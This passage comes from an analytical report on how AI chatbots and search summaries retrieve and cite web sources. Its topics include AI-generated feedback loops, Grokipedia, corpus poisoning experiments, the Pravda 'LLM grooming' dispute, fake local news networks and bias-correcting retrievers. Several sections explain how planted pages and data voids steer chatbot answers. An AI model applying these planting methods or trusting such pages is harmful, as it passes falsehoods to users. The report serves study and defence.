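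The number is even higher under a looser definition. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* reports that 87.8% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews were at least AI-assisted, a category that could include a human-written article with a few sentences tidied up by AI.

The systems may only be reflecting what is on the web, so none of this proves that they favor AI text. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of a preference, finding that AI Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones even after accounting for their search rank. Ahrefs found practically no relationship between how much AI text a page contained and its place in the list of citations. The two results are compatible because the first is about which pages Google cites and the second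 is about the order in which it lists them.

### The loop

If chatbots retrieve AI-generated text, they can end up retrieving their own answers. For example, someone asks a chatbot for the best kettles and publishes the answer as an article. The retriever finds the article the next time someone asks, and the new answer becomes the basis for another article, without anyone needing to test a kettle.

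Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated part of this process. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages through Google and then added AI-written articles one at a time. A small OpenAI model wrote these by combining the original pages, with instructions to work in keywords that would help them rank. With BM25 as the retriever, the results were:

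| AI share of all documents | AI share of the top ten | AI share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |

AI articles took over the results faster than they took over the collection, but accuracy hardly changed. That isn't surprising, because 66.8% of the AI articles were correct, compared with 51.7% of the original pages.

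A corpus loses independent evidence when some of its pages are rewrites of others. Suppose that each of three pages has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their authors worked separately, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of them are AI rewrites of the third that copy any mistake, the chance is 20%. Neither a reader who sees three citations nor a generator that receives only the text can distinguish these cases.

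Druck and Smith followed the loop for longer. Ten times, they gave GPT-5.2 the same six web pages and asked it to name the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. The answers differed, and one streamer, Squeezie, appeared in only two. The researchers then turned one answer into an article, replaced one of the web pages with it, and repeated the process. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One who had been in half the answers was now in all of them, and another who had appeared often was gone. Repeating the whole simulation produced different winners, so the result depended largely on luck.

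In the researchers' most realistic test, the new articles competed with the original pages in a search. The share of "best of" questions on which all ten answers named the same things still rose from 2% to 77%. A single AI article could start this convergence, because the models cited their own writing more than its quality seemed to justify. There was no similar convergence when the researchers added no AI articles.

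The real web should change more slowly than the simulated one, because the simulation added no new human writing and every new article answered exactly the question that would be asked next. Agreement isn't always bad, since a factual question should get the same answer every time. It is more dangerous for questions with several defensible answers. If one reply in five on rent control mentions an argument that the others leave out, that argument could disappear after a few rounds.

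An earlier simulation, *Spiral of Silence* (2024), shows how the loop can also affect accuracy. The model's correct texts came to rank above correct human ones, but when its answers were wrong, the growing volume of AI text could push documents with the right answer far down the rankings.

The web already contains plenty of AI-generated text, and chatbots cite it, but the evidence that this feedback loop narrows or corrupts their answers comes from simulations. The effect would be hard to observe on the live web because publishers rarely disclose which chatbot answer an article came from.

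### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Grokipedia is a large website that does disclose where its text came from. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers too liberal and calls "Wokepedia". According to Adair, Musk had xAI's language model, Grok, copy hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles, as their licence permits, and then add material from elsewhere on the internet. Other companies' chatbots now retrieve the resulting articles.

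Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles on the same subjects. Grokipedia's articles were much longer and had fewer references per word. They fell into two groups, one close to Wikipedia and one sharply different. In the second group, the news outlets that Grokipedia cited leaned further right than Wikipedia's, mainly in articles on history and religion or on literature and art. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* notes that the sample came from Wikipedia's most-edited pages, which probably overrepresent controversial subjects.

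Politicians' biographies show how emphasis can create a slant. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament tended to cite fewer high-quality sources and more low-quality ones than Wikipedia's. Its article on Keir Starmer emphasised criticism of his time as head of the prosecution service, including an accusation Musk himself had made. Even if such reports of criticism are accurate, a chatbot that summarises the article will probably repeat its emphasis.

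Grokipedia's defenders can reply that Wikipedia is also slanted, and research partly supports them. According to the audit of political neutrality, studies have found Wikipedia fairly neutral overall but less so in political articles. One earlier comparison found that framing in both encyclopedias was mostly left-leaning, but that Grokipedia was modestly to the right of Wikipedia. On that evidence, Grokipedia is closer to the centre on some subjects, and a developer who excludes it to stay neutral is also making a political choice.

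A different political lean doesn't excuse weaker sourcing. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that Grokipedia relies less on peer-reviewed research than Wikipedia does. Yasseri, quoted in PsyPost's *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable and cite fewer sources*, concludes that Grokipedia "selectively reshape[s] existing knowledge" rather than systematically correcting Wikipedia's alleged biases.

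Grokipedia also contains errors. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 in a Grokipedia biography of 5,600 words. A second article confused Adair with a baseball player of the same name. Wikipedia's biography had 700 words and no errors, though Adair thought it dwelt on trivial events and lacked any criticism. Adair also credits Grokipedia with finding details and context that Wikipedia often misses. But Grokipedia stopped updating in spring 2026 and resumed only in late September, so its articles became outdated in the meantime.

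Chatbots cite Wikipedia far more often than Grokipedia. A few months after Grokipedia's launch, Ahrefs found that about 263,000 (1.9%) of 13.6 million ChatGPT answers referred to Grokipedia and 2.9 million (21%) to the English Wikipedia, according to beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, which quotes the technology site The Verge. By October 2026, Ahrefs had counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a trade article unrelated to the audit of the same name. Wikipedia was cited about 70 times as often as Grokipedia in this count, compared with 11 times in the first. But the first count covered only ChatGPT and the English Wikipedia, so these figures aren't evidence that Grokipedia is being cited less relative to Wikipedia.

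Grokipedia's small share may understate its influence. The Verge reported that chatbots often cited it for obscure or very specific questions. A model's memory is weakest on these questions, and ClashEval suggested that this makes the model more likely to follow a mistaken document. ChatGPT often listed Grokipedia among the first sources, whereas Google's AI Overviews usually used it to supplement others.

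Grokipedia also does little to cover subjects that Wikipedia's volunteers neglected, because Musk's programmers started from Wikipedia's most popular articles. When a chatbot cites both encyclopedias, the reader seems to have two sources, although one may be largely a copy of the other.

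## Can outsiders plant the sources?

Anyone can find out that xAI runs Grokipedia, but an open corpus also includes pages by people who hide their identity or write mainly for chatbots. Planting a page can be very easy. One journalist falsely claimed in a single blog post to be a world champion competitive hot-dog eater. Within 24 hours, Google's AI search features were repeating the claim as fact, according to Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles*.

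The hoax probably worked because no other page covered the journalist's record as a hot-dog eater. Researchers call this a data void, where so few reliable documents address a question that unreliable ones dominate the search results.

Planted pages are more likely to be retrieved in a void, where few reliable pages match the question. Suppose someone plants ten pages with the same false claim, and the retriever picks five pages at random from all those that match the question. If 200 reliable pages also match, there is a 22% chance that at least one planted page is picked, and practically no chance that all five are planted. If only two reliable pages match, at least three of the five must be planted, and there is a 32% chance that all five are.

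Real search engines usually rank reputable sites higher rather than picking at random, but this helps only if a reputable site has covered the subject. Someone who wants to mislead a chatbot can choose a question that reputable sites have never covered, instead of trying to outrank the BBC on a famous topic.

### Poisoned corpora in the laboratory

Security researchers call the deliberate planting of sources "corpus poisoning." In the best-known experiment, PoisonedRAG, researchers chose questions and false answers, then added a few texts written for each question to a corpus of millions. The systems usually gave the false answer. Later experiments had similar success, some with only one planted text per question.

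An attack like this succeeds if the retriever ranks the planted text among its top few results and the generator then uses the claim in its answer. Neither condition is hard to meet. Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers favour short passages that repeat the question's wording, and the models tested in ClashEval often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from a document.

The experiments show that a basic RAG system has little defence once a hostile text is in its corpus. They are weaker evidence about web search, because the researchers put the texts into the corpus themselves and knew which questions they would ask. On the web, an attacker has to get a page indexed and ranked without knowing exactly what people will type, while search companies try to remove spam. The experiments more closely resemble a company assistant that searches a shared folder, where anyone with permission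 to add a file could plant a false returns policy.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known accusation of planting on the open web concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It concluded that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than people directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). This tactic, known as LLM grooming, is meant to get developers to train models on the falsehoods, or to get the search engines behind chatbots to index them.

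*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reached a different conclusion. On 22 April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot.

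The kind of question made a big difference. The number of answers in each row below follows from the study's design:

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers that cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Very specific claims that matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of questions. The citations appeared only in answers to narrow questions, so they attribute them to data voids. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and coding rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

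Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers rested on something else. This weakens the case that retrieved Pravda pages were the main problem, though Pravda could still have influenced the answers through training, which would leave no link. With just 13 questions, a slightly different selection could have changed the percentages considerably.

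The study's main inference is also open to doubt. The researchers found that chatbots cited propaganda only for narrow questions, but the same pattern would appear if propagandists understood data voids and wrote about obscure subjects on purpose. The researchers acknowledge that people can create voids artificially. Lawfare argues that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media and tune their stories for search engines, often mainly to get false claims into AI models.

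Both sides could therefore be right about Pravda. The network may be trying to reach chatbots and succeeding mainly on subjects nobody else has written about. If these gaps in coverage are the main problem, more reporting on neglected subjects would help even if nobody identified the propagandists. The Harvard study also warns that exaggerating the threat can serve the Kremlin, whose campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets.

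Later research gives the void explanation some support. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

### From 18% to 35%, and the figures for 2026

NewsGuard was already testing chatbots on false news stories before the Pravda dispute. In a 2024 audit, it used stories from 167 websites that posed as American local news and served Russian interests. It reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their answers.

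In NewsGuard's most quoted result, from August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news 35% of the time, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

Those refusals explain part of the rise. Corrections also rose, from 51% to 65%, if every response that neither repeated the claim nor declined to answer was a correction. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 of 69) to 35%, which is a clear deterioration but much less than a doubling.

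Chatbots had also gained access to the web. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard blamed both changes, and that the chatbots sometimes confused established publications with Russian imitations. One fabricated news report copied the look of the Romanian outlet Digi24 and used AI-generated audio of the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu. Six chatbots presented its claim as fact, and several cited Pravda sites, according to TechBriefly (2025).

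Neither explanation accounts for Perplexity's decline. Perplexity already searched the web in 2024, and it corrected every false claim in that year's test rather than refusing to answer. A year later, it repeated 46.67% of the false claims, according to The Decoder. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard did not explain the decline, noting only that users had complained on Reddit.

The results for individual chatbots are imprecise. The published rates, such as 10% for Claude and 56.67% for Inflection's Pi, are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that NewsGuard asked each chatbot 30 questions. Claude's 10% would then be three wrong answers. One of NewsGuard's three kinds of prompt imitated a malicious user trying to get around the safeguards, so an ordinary reader with a neutral question would probably have received fewer falsehoods than the average suggests.

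The figures for 2026 are lower. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for January, from 11 chatbots and ten false claims. In August, Lin and Blachez (2026) reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk false claims favouring China 24% of the time, and seven Chinese ones 53%. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. These refusals counted as failures, whereas in 2024 refusals had kept the rate of repeated falsehoods down.

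| Test | Chatbots | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | 10 | Repeated a false claim | 18% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | Repeated a false claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | Repeated a false claim | just over 28% |
| Lin and Blachez, August 2026 | 10 Western | Repeated a pro-China claim or otherwise failed to debunk it | 24% |
| Lin and Blachez, August 2026 | 7 Chinese | Repeated a pro-China claim or otherwise failed to debunk it | 53% |

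Only the first three rows are comparable. Even among those, the drop in January 2026 may have happened because the chatbots had improved or because the ten stories were easier.

### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

A chatbot's failure rate of a quarter or a third is easier to judge alongside the results from search engines, which people may use instead and which can also lead them to propaganda. NPR and NewsGuard's test, published in August 2026, compared six chatbots with search engines. The researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, and the other assumed that the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected the premise.

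The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of these was "muddled", and one that did none was a complete failure. The chatbots' average of about three-quarters includes only full debunks.

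Some of the muddled answers contained useful warnings, but not at the start. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

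For the comparison with search, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the story at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. This standard favors search engines, because one good link was enough even if few readers would have opened it. The chatbots still failed less often, but the four search engines included Russia's Yandex, which may have made ordinary search look worse.

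The chatbots' advantage probably comes from how they used their sources rather than from having better ones, since they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. A chatbot can compare several accounts and point out that one comes from state media, while readers given a list of links have to do that themselves.

The AI summaries shown above search results did worse than the chatbots. They debunked most of the stories overall, but they left stories unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 answers.

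Google disputed the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first objection applies to the muddled answers, but not to the comparison with search, which excluded those answers. The second is fair if the 30 questions are meant to show how often ordinary users encounter propaganda. But data voids occur mostly on rare questions, so a test of common ones would miss most of them.

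Google also said it had updated some of the responses. The queries Microsoft failed no longer produce a summary. Asking the same 30 questions again would therefore show little about how either company handles a new falsehood.

The researchers asked only in English. According to NPR, a study in *Nature* found that models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when the question was in Chinese. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language may not need to plant sources for chatbots.

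### Before and after the fact check

Even a well-known subject can be a data void in the first hours after a story breaks. On 20 October 2026, just after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it in a day. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview all repeated the accusation the morning after the video appeared, even though the pages the overview cited didn't mention it.

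Jessica Brandt, the article's author, argues that a chatbot gives such a claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". She says it is unclear whether the group was aiming at chatbots. A video made for social media can still spread falsehoods through chatbots if nobody has had time to publish a rebuttal.

A fact check should fill the void, and the British charity Full Fact has tested whether it does. Its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about false claims before and after publishing fact checks of them. Full Fact (2026) reports 39 major errors in five months. Before publication, Grok and ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Both, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash, also accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

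Some errors persisted after publication. Grok continued to treat the human chain as real, and two versions of Gemini did the same with a fake image of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II mission. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and kept claiming that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, when only the caption was false.

Many of the claims were about pictures and videos, which may explain why the articles didn't always help. A written fact check can correct an answer only if the system connects the picture with the words that describe it. The test also used claims that professional fact-checkers chose because they were false or misleading, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots make such errors in everyday use.

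### Partisan sites that look like local news

State and local election races are often data voids too, because many towns have lost their newspapers. Political groups have filled some of these voids with sites that look like local news, which critics call "pink slime". The Tow Center's *Pink Slime* found progressive and conservative funders behind these sites, though most of the sites it identified belonged to the Metric Media network, which has conservative and pro-business ties.

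In September 2026 NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico* of how seven chatbots handle such sites. They used election questions connected with six left-leaning sites and six right-leaning ones. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). The rates were:

| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
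|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of them, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. The sites' names can be misleading. American Independent Media runs *The Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind *The Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent*, the newspaper that reported who owned the two sites, has no connection with *The Alaska Independent*.

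The analysts chose questions connected with such sites, so the 48.2% doesn't mean that half of all election answers rely on them. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the gap isn't good evidence of a preference in the models. NewsGuard sells source ratings for chatbot users, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

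A month later, NPR found a smaller network with a more specific aim. NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited a site called the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

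It was one of ten similar sites, each promoting one Democrat in a close House race. They belonged to a group of 37, all but one of which were registered within eight minutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who ran them. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee and one of the candidates denied involvement.

NPR asked each chatbot 37 questions, and 19 of ChatGPT's answers cited the network of planted sites. None of Gemini's answers did, though it declined to answer seven questions. The sites didn't appear on Google's first page of results either. Earlier in October, at least one of them had ranked above Ballotpedia, an established election reference site, until Google took action over a policy violation. The difference between ChatGPT and Google's products suggests that a search company's spam controls can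 keep planted pages out of answers, at least after someone has noticed them.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can judge for themselves, and that it acts when people report problems. NPR then asked ChatGPT one question five more times, and it cited the *Beacon* every time.

The *Beacon*'s articles could mislead even if they were accurate. A candidate with 16 articles about their policies will seem to have a more detailed plan than an opponent with two paragraphs on a campaign page.

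### When marketing becomes deception

Generative engine optimization is the practice of writing and arranging web pages so that AI systems retrieve and cite them. It grew out of search engine optimization, which is meant to place a page high in a list of links.

Planting sources is often harmless and sometimes improves answers. When Dustin Lloyd ran in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, chatbots gave only basic information and left out Lloyd's focus on small businesses. Lloyd added a page of questions and answers to the campaign website. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that chatbots then connected Lloyd's life story with those policy goals. Voters got a fuller answer, and anyone who followed a link to the page could see that it was Lloyd's.

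Retrievers tend to favour such pages, and the operators of the *Beacon* network used the same question-and-answer format. They also explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers and gave every site a plain-text list of its articles for AI systems, which most websites don't have. By contrast, nearly half of reputable news sites ask ChatGPT's page-fetching crawler not to access their pages. Chatbots may therefore have easier access to sites run by the people with the most to gain from being cited than to reporting that could contradict them.

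Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, thinks it makes sense for campaigns to adapt their message for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. By that standard, Lloyd's page is acceptable and the *Beacon* isn't, even if every statement on both is true. The hot-dog post was deceptive in a different way, because its claim was false even though its author was a real journalist.

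People outside political campaigns also build fake newsrooms. PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* (2026) describes a network run by a former startup executive who had pleaded guilty to fraud and was helping other people with white-collar convictions repair their reputations. Creating such a site takes a $10 domain name and a prompt to an AI assistant, which invents the reporters and their biographies.

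Errors can spread in the same way without anyone intending to deceive. Ben Torres Ezrick built the website Ballot Brief to help voters find information about candidates, and hoped that chatbots would use it too. AI agents collected its material on thousands of candidates. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, found that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. One of the site's profiles credited the Ohio senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the mistake, according to Ifeng's *How did a website almost nobody visits become a source for AI?* (2026, in Chinese), a summary of the *Washington Post* investigation.

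The *Post* also had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides, covering every county in the United States. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found that many contained errors, which often came from inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for partners to supply trusted election information, but this didn't prevent significant errors.

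DiResta wants the people behind sites like the *Beacon* to disclose their funding, or at least to state that the sites are linked. That would help someone who opens the page, but a chatbot's user would benefit only if the chatbot passed the information on, which hardly ever happened in NewsGuard's audit.

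## The case for careful curation, and how well corrections work

Many of the failures in these tests began with an avoidable choice. The shop could have taken down its 2019 returns policy. Gemini answered the same election questions as ChatGPT without once citing the *Kalamazoo Beacon*'s network. People who hold the third view start from such cases. They accept the critics' evidence that retrieval can spread errors and prejudice, and the defenders' point that a document is easier to inspect and replace than something a model learned in training. They conclude that retrieval works if people choose, rank and read the sources with care.

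If the case for careful curation is right, a better choice at any stage should improve the answers with tolerable drawbacks. Researchers have tried this with the corpus, the retriever and the generator. Most corrections help somewhat, but one that works for one model or one kind of bias often fails for another.

### Choosing and balancing the corpus

A closed collection of expert documents, such as a legal publisher's practice guides, keeps planted pages out, but vetting the documents doesn't guarantee fewer wrong answers. In the 2024 test of legal tools, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as often as Lexis+ AI and gave far fewer accurate answers, because its vetted guides often didn't cover the question. The medical study found a similar problem with its reputable literature, and filtering the passages and rewriting the queries recovered some of the loss.

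Closed collections also leave out whatever their editors consider marginal. A nurse whose clinic has no scanner gets no help from guidelines written for rich countries, even if experts wrote them. When professionals disagree, the editors decide whether to include both views.

For disputes, a developer can balance the corpus instead. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with paired liberal and conservative statements on the same topics. They asked 200 neutral questions and had the model choose between a liberal and a conservative answer. Scores ranged from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative), with 0 meaning an even split. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.72 from memory and −0.25 with five passages from the balanced corpus. Because it never refused to choose, these scores mean that its share of liberal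 answers fell from 86% to about 63%.

An unbalanced corpus had the opposite effect in a test about gender. The researchers asked, for example, whose work as a philosopher had impact, and offered Plato and Susanne Langer as answers. The corpus contained the introductions of Wikipedia articles about historical figures, about three-quarters of them men. Without retrieval, Llama chose men only slightly more often than women (−0.07, where −1 means always men), but with one retrieved biography it chose men 90% of the time.

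Deleting enough men's biographies to match the number of women's would have removed about half of this corpus and the knowledge it contained. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) gives this loss as a reason to correct the retriever instead. (This is not the Kim group from the medical study.) Filtering may also fail to make models fairer, since Hu and colleagues found that models could become less fair even when the corpus contained no unfair documents.

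### Labelling the sources

A company can also leave doubtful pages in the corpus and warn readers about them. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension would show trust scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. When ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension showed a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution".

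People seldom open citations, but such a label shows them a score beside the link without a click. The label appears after the chatbot has written its answer, though, so it can change only how much the reader trusts that answer. The extension is also sold separately, for $4.95 a month. NewsGuard's page in the Chrome store lists about 20,000 users, while OpenAI counted 400 million weekly users in early 2025.

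NewsGuard's extension covers more than 13,000 news and information sites. The company also sells businesses ratings of 35,000 sources, which it says account for over 95% of engagement. These ratings can still miss sites that chatbots cite, because chatbots often cite sites that hardly anyone visits. Most of the 7,675 sites in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study appeared only once. Someone can also register dozens of fake newspapers in a few minutes and use them before any rater has heard of them.

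Scoring a whole site also gives its good and bad pages the same score. Gemini's mistake about Elon Musk began with a satirical segment from Radio France, a respected broadcaster. The shop's two returns policies would have the same score, though only one is in force.

### Retraining the retriever

Kim and colleagues tried to cancel a model's bias by biasing the retriever in the opposite direction. They used questions that either a man or a woman could answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking records?", and political questions with a liberal and a conservative answer. They trained a small embedding model to prefer documents about women or documents with conservative views. By varying the training, they made 120 versions with different degrees of bias and connected 40 of them to six language models.

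The bias of the whole system followed a straight line:

$$R_b=s\,E_b+L_b+\epsilon$$

$R_b$ is the bias of the answers, and $E_b$ is the bias of the documents the retriever ranks first. $L_b$ is the language model's bias without documents, $s$ is how strongly the model follows the documents, and $\epsilon$ is whatever the other terms don't explain. Each bias runs from −1 (toward men or liberal views) to +1 (toward women or conservative views).

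The ordinary retriever had a political bias of −0.43. For five of the language models, the published figures also give the retriever bias at which the answers come out even. A line through those two points gives a rough value for $s$:

| Model | Bias from memory | Bias with ordinary retriever | Retriever bias needed for even answers | Approximate $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
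| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.1 |

The largest Llama followed the documents so closely that a nearly neutral retriever was enough to balance its answers, while Mistral needed one that leaned heavily to the right. A company that corrected its retriever for Mistral and later switched to the largest Llama would get answers with a strong conservative slant.

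The model's bias when it answers from memory is a poor guide to how much correction it needs. For the smallest Llama, the line puts the bias of the answers at about −0.24 when the retriever is neutral. The formula's $L_b$ is −0.85, so the unexplained term has to make up the difference of 0.61. Kim and colleagues attribute this term to factors such as the quality and relevance of the documents. The relation is useful only after someone has measured the system with several retrievers.

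On the gender questions, the four models whose published values are legible needed a retriever bias between 0.32 and 0.38 for their answers to name men and women equally often. If every document were about either a man or a woman, 66–69% of the top documents would have to be about women. An embedding model with 109 million parameters could offset the bias of a language model with 405 billion in this way.

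In most cases, the correction had little effect on ordinary searches. On a collection of retrieval tests, the original embedding model scored 0.526 for the relevance of its first result, and the versions that evened out the gender answers scored between 0.519 and 0.528. The political correction lowered the score more for some models, and the version for the smallest Llama scored 0.481.

Kim and colleagues offer no way to pick the right version before testing. Their method also corrects one bias at a time. In some additional tests, the documents influenced a model too little for any retriever to bring the bias in the model's answers to zero.

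### Sharing places between equally useful documents

Retrievers can also be unfair to the people who wrote the documents. If two companies' pages are equally useful for a question about running shoes, but one scores a hair higher, an ordinary retriever that returns one page will return that page every time. *Towards Fair RAG*, by To Eun Kim and Fernando Diaz of Carnegie Mellon University, tests a retriever that draws documents by lot, with better odds for higher scores. The probability that document $d$ gets the next place is

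$$p(d)=\frac{e^{\,s_d^{\alpha}}}{\sum_{j}e^{\,s_j^{\alpha}}}$$

The sum covers the documents that have not yet been placed. Here $s_d$ is the document's score, rescaled to lie between 1 and 2, and $\alpha$ controls how much the scores matter.

Suppose the generator receives one page per search. Pages A and B are equally useful and have rescaled scores of 2.0 and 1.9, while page C is useless and has a score of 1.0. A page's exposure is the share of searches in which the generator receives it. The disparity is the sum of the squared exposures.

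| Setting | A | B | C | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=8$ | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| $\alpha=4$ | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.91 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 58% | 39% | 3% | 0.49 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 44% | 40% | 16% | 0.38 |
| Ideal | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |

At $\alpha=2$ the two useful pages share the place almost as they should. Lowering $\alpha$ below 2 reduces the disparity, but mostly by giving searches to the useless page, so a developer who only minimised disparity would make the system worse.

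The experiment combined three retrievers with four generators on seven personalisation tasks, such as writing a headline in a journalist's style from that journalist's earlier articles. A little randomness in the ranking generally did no harm. With disparity between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means the same ranking every time, all twelve systems did at least as well as usual on the headline task, and eight did on a classification task. Only three of these 24 results were statistically significant improvements, so it is safer to conclude that a little randomness did no harm than that it helped. With disparity below 0.2, quality fell significantly in 21 of the 24 cases.

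These tasks suited random selection. In the headline task, 31% of the documents were useful to the generator, so a random choice was often a good one. The share is usually far smaller on the open web. If only one page in a thousand were useful, choosing at random from a wide range of pages would mostly retrieve useless ones.

Fair retrieval doesn't guarantee fair credit, either. Kim and Diaz used a separate model to judge which retrieved documents supported the answer. Fairer retrieval usually spread that support more evenly, but when most of the documents were marginally useful, the answers tended to draw on only a few. If a chatbot's maker paid publishers by use, counting the pages in the prompt could produce quite different payments from counting the pages that supported the answer. Kim and Diaz also warn that random draws could lead to payments for irrelevant pages.

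### Choosing passages by their effect on the answer

The retriever that Kim and colleagues retrained supplied only one document. Real systems supply several, and a model may pay more attention to some places in the list than to others. Zhao and colleagues extend the formula to five places:

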